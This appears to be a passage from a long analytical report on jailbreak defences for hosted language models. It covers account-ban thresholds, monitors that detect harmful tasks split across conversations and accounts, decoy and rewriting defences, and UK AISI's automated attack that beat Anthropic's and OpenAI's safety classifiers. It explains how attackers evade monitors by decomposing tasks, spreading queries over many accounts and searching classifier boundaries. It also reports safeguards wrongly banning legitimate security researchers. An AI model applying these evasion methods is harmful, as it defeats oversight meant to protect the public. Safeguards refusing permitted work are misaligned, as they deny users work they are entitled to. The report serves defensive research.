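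Combined with account bans, rate limits can reduce the number of attempts an attacker makes before losing the account. Suppose the provider closes an account after three flags and an hour-long review. At one request a minute, the attacker gets 60 more attempts during the review and has a 75% chance of success overall. At one request every ten minutes, the attacker gets six more attempts and the chance falls to 27%. A provider could therefore slow down only the accounts under review. Running extra checks on every request from a suspicious account, as OpenAI sometimes does, should also help, because it lowers p during the review.

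By the same calculation, an attacker who makes 50 attempts a day for a week during OpenAI's warning period has a better than 99.9% chance of at least one success if p stays at 0.02. The period is tolerable only if OpenAI acts sooner against obvious attackers or blocks enough requests in the meantime to make p much smaller.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on how easily they can replace a closed account. With a limit of three flags per account, the chance is 18% with one account, 62% with five and 86% with ten, because each account adds to the total number of flags the attacker can receive. Requiring a payment card or an identity document makes new accounts harder to obtain, and linking a new account to a banned one can prevent it from starting with a clean record.

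Some groups have evidently found it easy to get many accounts. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The companies allegedly wanted to copy Claude's abilities into their own models, so most of the exchanges were probably not jailbreak attempts and would not have drawn the same flags. But a three-flag limit would barely hinder an attacker with even a small fraction of those accounts. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) describes a malware developer who also spread their work over many short-lived accounts.

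### What the independence assumption hides

The model treats attempts as independent, each with the same chances of succeeding and of being flagged. But some requests are much harder than others, as the last section showed. If half of them have a 0.04 chance of success per attempt and the other half never succeed, the average is still 0.02, but the attacker's chance of success before the tenth flag falls from 48% to 36%. A lenient threshold would then let somewhat fewer attacks succeed than the simple model predicts.

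Differences in the flag rate are more dangerous. Suppose the classifier flags 60% of attempts in half of attacks and none in the other half, so that its average flag rate is still 30%. With a limit of three flags, attackers succeed about 55% of the time instead of 18%, because those whose prompts are never flagged can continue indefinitely. A provider that knows only the average could badly overestimate its protection. It would need to know how the flag rate varies between kinds of attack, including kinds it may never have detected.

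An iterative attack may also raise p during the race as it learns from the responses.

This calculation also stops at the first success, though a harmful project may need many answers. If the attacker needs five successes before the third flag and has to find each one from scratch, the chance of succeeding falls from 18% to about 1 in 56,000. A jailbreak that keeps working on new requests removes this protection, because p rises above 0.02 after the first success. Account-level enforcement therefore works best against attackers who have to start over for every question.

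Honest customers' flags are not independent either. The customer in the table is flagged at random, on average 1.4 times a week, but a malware analyst sends suspicious-looking requests all day. If the classifier flags one in 20 of the analyst's 200 daily requests, they collect ten flags a day. Raising the threshold protects the customer flagged at random but does very little for the analyst.

### Bans on legitimate work

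On October 23, 2026, OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j. About two days earlier, the researcher had posted about gaining full control of their own Samsung television to find out what data it collected. According to the Vietnamese outlet CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), OpenAI's email gave only the label "Cyber Abuse" and a button for appeals. The researcher said the ban had cost them about $500.

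log4j denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities. As Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio* reports, they said they had used the tools only for reverse engineering on their own machine, which means taking finished software apart to see how it works. They blamed a primitive classifier. The exact cause is uncertain. Tom's Hardware connects the ban with the television, but CafeF notes that log4j's post about the ban did not mention it and that OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it had flagged.

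The closest thing to a public reply was an X post by Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, he wrote that people should not lose their accounts just for reverse-engineering devices. He called the restrictions largely accidental and said a fix was coming. He thereby acknowledged that the safeguards had been restricting work OpenAI wants to allow, though this was one employee's post and not a decision on log4j's account.

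Other complaints are harder to assess. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs describes losing an account after pasting in candidates' CVs. This was plausibly a mistake, since the CV of someone who tests companies' defences is full of attack terms, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what else the account had done.

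Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) describes Anthropic users being blocked from reverse engineering with Claude Opus 5.5 in late October. One developer was blocked while checking software he was writing himself, but the same work went through on an older model. Another user reported a suspension that Anthropic later reversed.

These people wanted to use a model for security work. Researchers who test the model's own safeguards are in a more awkward position, because their work requires trying to jailbreak it. OpenAI can warn users for attempting to bypass safeguards, whatever their motive, and a careful study of query counts may need thousands of attempts.

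In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means testing a system by attacking it), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for two protections for good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect them from being sued, and a technical one would protect them from account suspensions. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies, so that companies could not simply choose who evaluates them.

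An attacker would also want an exemption from bans. In the race model, an exempt account never closes, so with p = 0.02 the attacker eventually succeeds. The proposal therefore depends on vetting people before they start and being able to trace what they do. It seems workable for a university team with a fixed project, but it offers less to someone like log4j, who was curious about a television and had no institution to vouch for them.

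### Appeals and trusted access

OpenAI accepts appeals against warnings, suspensions and closures, and Anthropic accepts appeals against bans. Neither guarantees that the user will get the account back. CafeF reports unverified claims from two users. One said OpenAI refused their appeal within an hour with a stock message, and the other said repeated appeals restored their account in about 20 minutes.

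Anthropic publishes totals for three of the periods since mid-2024 in *Platform Security* (2025) and in the 2025 and 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
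| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's account bans rose more than sixteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Part of the rise may come from a change in what Anthropic counts, because its 2026 report mentions violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, while earlier reports mention only the usage policy. The totals do not show how many bans followed jailbreak attempts.

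The error rate is also uncertain. If everyone Anthropic wrongly banned in early 2026 appealed and won, about 42,000 bans were mistakes, or 0.4% of the total. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, about 1.2 million were. The lower figure seems closer to the truth, because someone running hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But it would be too low if some honest users gave up without appealing, as they may have.

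Companies sometimes reverse bans in bulk. In the Google developer forum thread *Account banned for using opencode, I didn't know*, a reply apparently from Google staff announces an automatic unban for everyone affected by a wave of bans over third-party tools. Those bans were unrelated to jailbreaks, but they show that one enforcement rule can affect many people before anyone corrects it.

Appeals come only after the damage is done, so trusted-access programmes try to prevent it by verifying customers in advance. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which has run since February 2026, verified defenders get fewer refusals when they analyse malware or reverse-engineer software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels, Blue and Red, and the Red level includes specialist cyber models. According to CafeF, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own tests, compared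 with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. Security professionals without approval may therefore be unable to use the model for such work.

Approval applies only to a particular person or service, in a particular organisation, project, model and product. GPT-6 Cyber customers must also list the IP addresses they will connect from. These conditions make a stolen or shared login less useful to an attacker. OpenAI runs a separate programme for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a Cyber Verification Program with its own security requirements, and a model safety bug bounty that pays people who report weaknesses.

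In the race model, trusted access separates customers before anyone counts their flags. A provider can tolerate suspicious requests from malware analysts it has verified and still set a low threshold for everybody else. Legitimate users who haven't been approved are worse off, because the lower threshold also applies to them. It is not clear whether log4j had applied to any of OpenAI's programmes. Trusted access also lets the company choose the researchers, which the safe-harbour proposal was meant to avoid.

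Some users who run into these restrictions stop using hosted models. After the ban, log4j bought more computers to run models at home. Matt Brown, a security consultant quoted by IBTimes UK, said overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. When a model runs on the user's own machine, no provider receives the queries and there is no account to close.

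## 2025–2026: detecting attack patterns across conversations and accounts

Account-level enforcement depends on flags, which safety classifiers usually raise only when a single interaction looks suspicious. In some misuse, no single interaction does. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a real fraud in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions, which honest applicants do too. To detect such a scheme, a provider has to look at many queries together, sometimes across many accounts.

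Providers publish some types of evidence they use to detect attack patterns across conversations and accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions repeated prompt structures, coordinated timing, shared payment methods, IP addresses and request metadata. Each of these can also have a harmless cause.

| Evidence | What it may reveal | Harmless behaviour that looks the same |
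|---|---|---|
| Flags that build up over weeks | repeated attempts at misuse | a malware analyst's daily work |
| Near-duplicate requests | repeated sampling, such as Best-of-N | software that sends the same long instructions every time |
| One request varied systematically | an automated search for a jailbreak | a company testing different wordings of its own prompt |
| Accounts that start and stop together | one operator behind several accounts | a class beginning an exercise |
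| Shared payment or network data | one owner behind several accounts | a family, an office or a university |

### A harmful task split into harmless questions

Brown and colleagues built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a procedure for generating test questions, to measure how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task and how easily a provider could notice. Their attacker uses a weak open model, which will answer anything but lacks the knowledge to complete the task, and a strong hosted model, which has the knowledge but refuses. The attacker has the weak model split the task into smaller questions, sends those to the strong model, and has the weak model combine the answers. The provider receives only the smaller questions, but it can link them all to one user, even across separate conversations.

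The attacker's gain, which the team calls misuse uplift, is

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack(T) is the share of the tasks in set T that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak(T) is the share that the weak model completes alone.

Existing test sets could not measure this. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, two Claude models answered over 99.9% of the questions without refusing, so an attacker had no reason to split them up. Other sets contained requests that models refuse, but weak models could already handle most of them. The team therefore needed questions that were both difficult and forbidden, and produced them in four steps:

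1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics.
2. The team kept the questions on which GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 all gave the same answer, and treated that answer as correct.
3. It kept those that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused.
4. It kept those that two weaker open models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

The paper gives two different figures for the number of initial candidates, 4,800 and 7,500. The second step left 4,042 candidates and the third left 1,227, and the final set has only 50 biology questions. The team also made 15 cybersecurity questions, on which splitting helped less, partly because models refused fewer of them to begin with. Three models can share a mistake, so some of the accepted answers may be wrong. But models' scores on the biology questions had a correlation of 0.94 with their general ability in biology, compared with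 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions.

Each attack could call the strong model up to twelve times per question. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly with the team's improved splitting method.

| Strong model | Asked directly | PAIR | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
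| o3 | 31.3% | 46.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 64.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 84.7% | 81.2% |

Splitting helped most against the models that refused most often. On GPT-5, PAIR scored below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, because refusals count as wrong answers. Splitting scored about twice the guessing rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini answered most questions when asked directly, so splitting had less room to improve the results.

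The benefit came from the strong model's knowledge, not just from the extra calls. Splitting lowered the score on WMDP questions, which the strong model answers without refusing.

GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the smaller questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. If the models refused most of the rest, the attack would have produced refusals that the provider could count.

### What the detectors missed and caught

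Brown and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish harmful prompts, derived from BSD questions, from harmless ones, derived from WMDP questions. This is hard because both groups concern hazardous subjects. They report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

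| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Split-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, one prompt at a time | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 trained on examples of these attacks, one prompt at a time | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| The trained Llama Guard 3, reading a user's most suspicious prompts together | not given | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, reading a user's most suspicious prompts together | not given | 0.86 |

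The standard classifier did little better than guessing on single split-up questions. Training helped, but only with examples of the same attack the classifier would face.

The team then moved to stateful detection. The simplest version gave a classifier the user's most recent queries (fewer than 100). It worked when about half of an attacker's queries were harmful, but failed when harmless queries greatly outnumbered harmful ones.

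A better version keeps a buffer of up to 30 prompts from each user, choosing those the trained Llama Guard scored highest, however old they are. When a new query arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts together and labels the user as harmful or benign, and the system refuses further requests from users labeled harmful. In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 queries each, the buffer raised Llama 3 70B's AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard's AUC rose by only 0.03, perhaps because only a more capable model can notice that individually unremarkable questions have a common purpose.

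A provider would still find it hard to use a detector with an AUC of 0.86, because AUC covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a large share of honest customers. If the scores of harmful and benign users followed bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 60% of harmful users at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only 21% at a rate of 1% and 6% at a rate of 0.1%. The actual scores may be distributed differently, but the team did find that false alarms became a serious problem when harmful queries were a small part of an attacker's traffic.

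AUC also doesn't measure whether a flag comes in time. Answering one BSD question took at most twelve calls, so an attacker who wanted a single answer could get it before the buffer held much evidence.

### Catching a split-up task in time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures timing in misuse monitoring for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a browser or an email program. One design it tests is the sequential monitor, which Chen and colleagues (not the team behind the 2019 image detector) introduced in 2025 for tasks split across several requests. After every message, this monitor reads the conversation so far and judges the intent of all the requests together. It needs only one model call per message, although each call processes more text than the last.

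The benchmark includes 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen requests (median seven), and 583 harmless counterparts. Gemma 4, an open Google model, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tool calls.

A flag counts as timely only if it comes between when the agent first commits to something harmful and when the attacker's goal is complete. In one transcript, at message 25 the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 1 would interrupt still-harmless work, and a flag at message 71 would come too late.

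Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored well on the usual measure, with an AUC of 0.95 on split-up tasks. But none of the 17 monitor configurations was good at timing its first flag, even though the median window was ten messages long. The 0.95 is not comparable with Brown and colleagues' 0.86, because these monitors could read the agent's replies and tool calls within one conversation, while their buffer held only prompts.

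Giving a monitor more history does not necessarily improve detection. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that simply received more history missed the task, and only a monitor that tracked how suspicion built up caught it.

### Adding up what a user has obtained

A monitor that reads each conversation separately cannot connect requests made in different ones. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested how much this helps an attacker by splitting two harmful tasks into parts and giving them to nine models in one prompt, over successive turns of one conversation, or in separate conversations with no shared history. An attack counted as successful if it obtained at least half of the required components. The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% with one conversation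 and 37.4% with separate conversations. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the conversations were separate, which gave the provider fewer refusals to count. Splitting did not meaningfully help against GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Magnet, their proposed detector, tracks what a user has obtained instead of what the user appears to want. Experts first list the components of each known kind of attack. For every conversation, the system records a 1 for each listed component that the model produced and a 0 for each that it did not. After n conversations, the user's inventory is

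I = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n,

where v_j is the record of conversation j. A component is in the inventory if any conversation has produced it. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of the components of any one attack. Harmless conversations add nothing to the inventory and cannot dilute it, which was the weakness of the detector that read only recent queries.

However, an honest user's inventory never shrinks either. A web developer may ask for a login page in March and code for sending email in June, and both can be components of a phishing kit. Letting old entries expire would protect the developer but also help a patient attacker. Magnet also covers only the attacks its experts thought to list, and it assumes the attacker uses a single account.

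### Coordinated accounts

Brown and colleagues make the same single-account assumption. They argue that it is still useful because each new account requires money and effort, and switching between accounts can itself create suspicious patterns. A provider can look for those patterns with batch-level monitoring, which examines traffic over many interactions and possibly many accounts.

The most detailed published case is Anthropic's February 2026 report on three Chinese companies that allegedly used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation differs from jailbreaking, and most of the queries asked for ordinary help with coding, reasoning or tool use. But like a large jailbreak search, it produces many related queries spread over many accounts.

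Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Request metadata helped Anthropic trace accounts to particular people at DeepSeek and Moonshot, and in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their platforms.

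The companies reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it, so Anthropic had to identify the network of accounts.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In its report, Anthropic does not say how many of the 13 million exchanges came before the discovery, or how many innocent accounts the same tools flagged.

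These campaigns were also so large that detecting them is weak evidence that the tools would detect a jailbreak search. PAIR used an average of 58 queries per request against GPT-4, so MiniMax's alleged traffic would have covered more than 220,000 such searches. A detector could find a campaign of that size and still miss one attacker who spread 58 queries over five accounts.

### How many flagged accounts belong to attackers

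A small error rate per query becomes a large one over an account's history. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless queries and its errors are independent. An innocent account that sends 1,000 queries then has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.999^1000).

If a provider waits for the sixth flag before acting, it will wrongly act against about 0.06% of innocent accounts that send 1,000 queries. But the same rule would wrongly catch about 93% of innocent accounts that send 10,000 queries, a volume that is not unusual for a business using the API. The provider therefore has to set the threshold according to how much a customer uses the service.

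When attackers are rare, even a detector with a low error rate per account produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million accounts belong to attackers, and a detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers, so a provider that banned them all would mostly ban innocent customers.

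The next table uses hypothetical rates to show what further checks could add. The reviewers in the second row correctly judge 95% of attackers' accounts and 95% of innocent ones. The second signal, which might be a shared payment method, is present in 80% of attackers' accounts and 1% of innocent ones.

| Method | Attackers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers |
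|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Detector, then human review | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Detector and an independent second signal | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| Detector and a second signal that half of the wrongly flagged accounts share | 72 | 500 | 13% |

Human review helps a great deal but takes time. At 15 minutes per account, 1,090 accounts would keep one reviewer busy for almost seven weeks. Fifteen minutes is probably too little for a task split across conversations, since the reviewer might have to read dozens of dull ones to find the connection. Reviewers also see only the accounts the detector flagged, so they cannot find the ten attackers it missed.

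Combining signals works best when their errors have different causes. For example, students on one course may send similar questions at the same hour from the same university network. Similarity, timing and network data would then all suggest a coordinated attack, but because they share one innocent cause, the three signals together would provide little more evidence than one. The last row of the table shows this situation.

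Researchers who study monitors often accept far higher error rates than these. Pramod and colleagues allowed up to 10% of harmless transcripts to be flagged. If a service with a million customers wrongly flagged accounts at that rate, it would have about 100,000 innocent people to review. The service could still use such a monitor to choose which requests get an extra automated check, where a mistake would delay the customer by a second or two.

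### The privacy cost of keeping and linking queries

To find 90 attackers in this example, the provider has to keep and link the queries of 999,900 other people. Some may have asked about an illness in one conversation and a debt in another, and would not want anyone to connect the two. The linked queries form a profile that no single conversation contained, and a hacker, a court or a curious employee might obtain it. Payment and network data can also connect an anonymous account to a real name, which could endanger a dissident even if the provider never suspects them.

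Some designs need less data than others. Brown and colleagues' buffer stores at most 30 prompts per user, but it selects the most suspicious ones, which may well be the ones an innocent user would least want a stranger to read. A provider could in principle store Magnet's inventory as a row of ones and zeros and delete the conversations. That would expose much less, but a customer who appealed would have no conversations to cite as evidence, and a reviewer could not check whether the login page was for a bakery. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, described in the last section, involves a similar trade-off.

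Deleting records after 30 days limits the damage from a leak, but it also lets an attacker avoid detection by working slowly. Brown and colleagues suggest that providers consider stronger identity or payment checks, but those would make anonymous use harder for everyone. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. This helps against networks that use several services, but a wrong indicator may lead companies to suspect a customer they have never dealt with.

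### Giving the attacker misleading feedback

Some defences try to make an attacker's queries less useful without first identifying the attacker. Blacklight's designers considered giving misleading answers to image attacks but decided against it. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAct, which gives misleading answers to attacks on language models. ProAct checks whether the model has refused a request for safety reasons. If it has, a second model writes a decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak but contains nothing harmful, such as a meaningless string presented as encoded instructions. A third model judges whether the decoy is convincing and sends it back for revision if it isn't. An automated attack that accepts the decoy as a success stops searching.

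The team tested ProAct with four attacks, six target models and four sets of harmful requests. These are the success rates on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model.

| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 46% | 4% |
| TAP | 67% | 12% |
| DAGR | 85% | 38% |
| X-Teaming, which works over a whole conversation | 99% | 64% |

Averaged over all attacks and request sets, the reduction ranged from 11 percentage points on GPT-5 mini, which already resisted most attacks, to 61 on a small Qwen model. ProAct can act only when something has detected the attack, so it works better alongside another defence. When an output filter was the only defence, X-Teaming succeeded on 8% to 26% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini, depending on the request set. Adding ProAct cut this to 2% or less.

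Zhao and colleagues also provide some evidence that refusals help attackers. Among successful PAIR attacks on a model with an input filter, 12% succeeded at the first step and 44% at the fourth. If feedback made no difference and each attempt had the same chance of success, the first step would have produced the most successes. Chao and colleagues had found roughly this early peak on Vicuna, a much easier target, so feedback may matter more when a filter stops most first attempts.

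ProAct depends on the attacker's judge accepting the decoy, and a person who reads the answer carefully may not be fooled. It might also give the provider fewer suspicious queries to flag, because the attack stops early.

The published tests provide little evidence about how ProAct affects ordinary users. Scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, did not change, and ProAct added only about 377 tokens of processing to a harmless request. But IFEval's prompts are harmless and rarely lead to refusals, so ProAct seldom had a reason to act. The risk is to users whose legitimate requests the model wrongly refuses. A nurse whose question about overdoses is refused would normally know to look elsewhere. With ProAct, she might instead get a deliberately useless response that looks like an answer.

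*Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures some of the drawbacks of a system that combines decoys with delays and keeps a record of the conversation. The system detected 98% of attacks in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Quality scores for ordinary conversations fell from 8.43 to 7.82 with GPT-5 and from 9.31 to 7.71 with DeepSeek-V3, and each turn took an extra 1.2 to 1.5 seconds. Attacks over several turns succeeded 3.2% of the time on average, compared with about 4.3% for the best of five simpler defences, so the decoys and delays added rather little protection given the false alarms, lower quality and slower responses.

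In *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025) describe a defence that learns from an attacker's failed attempts. A small model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the target model. They first trained this rewriter to recover the plain harmful request from a jailbreak, then to rewrite prompts so that the target would refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones well. During use, the system treats each refusal as a sign of an attack and keeps adjusting the rewriter so that similar prompts will also fail.

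An iterative attack sends many similar prompts, which could push the rewriter too far in one direction. The system therefore splits each new adjustment g into a part that points the same way as recent adjustments, g_same, and a part that doesn't, g_new. It applies

g′ = 0.01 × g_same + g_new,

so that repetition has little effect and new information has its full effect.

The team tested the defence against five iterative attacks on three models, although one attack needed gradients and could not run on GPT-4o mini. The success rates for PAIR, with Llama Guard as the judge, were as follows.

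| Target | No defence | Rewriting without updates | Rewriting with updates during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 43% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 | 88% | 58% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 61% | 31% |

Rewriting alone gave about half or more of the protection, and learning from the attack added the rest. Responses to harmless prompts were slightly closer to human-written reference answers with the defence than without it, perhaps because the rewriter made the prompts clearer. This measure does not count wrongful refusals. The system identifies refusals by searching for any of 208 stock phrases and does not check whether they were justified, so the rewriter also learns from wrongful refusals, such as one given to a chemistry student.

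Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that the updates require extra computation, which could be a problem for services that have to answer in real time. The defence protects privacy better than the detectors described earlier because it doesn't need to know which account sent a prompt. It can also learn from an attack that moves between accounts. But all customers share the same rewriter, so wrongly refusing one person can make the service more likely to refuse others.

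## February 2026: an automated attack that needed hundreds of thousands of queries

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published an automated attack that used over ten thousand times as many queries as PAIR averaged per request against GPT-4. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack defeated safety classifiers at Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack learned only from whether the provider blocked each input. Each search produced a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests without being redesigned, so the queries went toward a reusable attack rather than a single answer.

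### The two defences

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what goes into Claude and what comes out. They take their name from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is acceptable. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude writes many example prompts and answers based on these rules, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on those examples.

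Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two long tests by human attackers. In the first, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to make a protected prototype answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version, which cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

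Anthropic then let the public attack the lighter version for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and over 300,000 chats on eight questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers withstood the attacks for five days, then four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, while the other two participants succeeded without a single reusable method.

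AISI cites an impressive record of only one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming, but professional testers had already had more success. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reported that British and American government teams had found universal jailbreaks of the company's safeguards and built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. The 2026 attack on the classifiers did not need an existing jailbreak to start from.

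The other target was OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, which checks prompts. People had broken GPT-5's safeguards before, but only with considerable effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies says AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later. On a single model, they needed around five hours to break the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes to break those for other harmful subjects. Davies credits the companies' investment in safeguards for most of the improvement, though AISI had still broken every model it tested.

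### 660,000 queries for $330

| Defence | Queries | Cost | Cost per query | Time at one query a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | about 660,000 | about $330 | 0.05 cents | 7.6 days |
| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | about 800,000 | about $210 | 0.03 cents | 9.3 days |

Each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less, so money was no barrier. If the provider had charged one cent per query, the search against Anthropic's classifiers would have cost $6,600, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group.

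A rate limit of 60 requests a minute, as in the earlier example, would stretch the search over a week or more but wouldn't prevent it. The search would be impractical without automation. Participants in Anthropic's public test averaged about 80 chats per hour of effort. At that rate, one person would need over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to send 660,000 queries.

The number of queries depends heavily on the strength of the classifier. AISI's team also attacked a simple classifier it had made by prompting GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Those searches took 25,000 to 30,000 queries, so the commercial classifiers required between 22 and 32 times as many. A version of Best-of-N, which doesn't learn from responses, failed to find a working attack even on the simple classifier.

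The cost of the queries also excludes most of the work. According to UK AISI, the attack took months of research and development, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. If that researcher's time cost $10,000 a month, one month would cost 30 times as much as the queries. AISI withheld some details of the method and all code and attack text. It found that experienced engineers working from the public paper still had substantial development to do.

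AISI points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who would have smaller query budgets and less time. By that standard, the classifiers did not fail just because a government laboratory bypassed them after months of work. It is less clear how long that standard will remain adequate, because the team thinks sophisticated attackers are probably exploring similar approaches already, and a working program can be passed on to people who could not have written it.

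### What the scores measure

AISI tested the finished attacks on harmful biology questions that the searches had not used. It scored each answer against a rubric listing specific technical details that a useful answer would contain.

| Test | Average score | Best score in 50 queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, attack alone | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Constitutional Classifiers, attack with basic prompting strategies | 68% | 80.4% |
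| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

Without the attack, the average score was 0% in both cases. An average of 25.5% means that the answers earned about a quarter of the available credit, which could come from a few good answers or many weak ones, so it is not an attack success rate. The averages also exclude attempts that returned nothing and would be lower if every query were counted. AISI wrote separate test material to match each company's policies, so the table can't be used to compare the companies' classifiers.

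In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work across many questions and leave the answers detailed and correct. An attack that yields 25.5% of the details would be a poor guide for such a project, but adding basic prompting raises the figure to 68%, which brings the attack much closer to the kind Anthropic worries about most.

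Anthropic confirmed that the attack was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to beat Constitutional Classifiers, and that it would have qualified as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty. That programme pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is 136 times what AISI spent on queries. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten its GPT-5 input classifier without starting from human-written attacks.

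The attack defeats only the classifiers. AISI used a basic jailbreak found by a person to stop the models themselves from refusing, and says such jailbreaks are much easier to develop. The GPT-5 result also covers only one layer of OpenAI's protection and gives little information about the account enforcement behind it.

### Accounts that could not be banned

AISI developed and ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans and other enforcement. It says that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account, and acknowledges that the attack would lead to bans on a range of systems under realistic conditions. The 660,000 figure is therefore the number of queries the search took without interruption.

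An attacker without the exemption would have to keep replacing accounts. AISI has not published how many of its queries the classifiers flagged. The next table shows how many accounts the search against Anthropic would use up at different flag rates if the provider closed each account as soon as it received its third or tenth flag.

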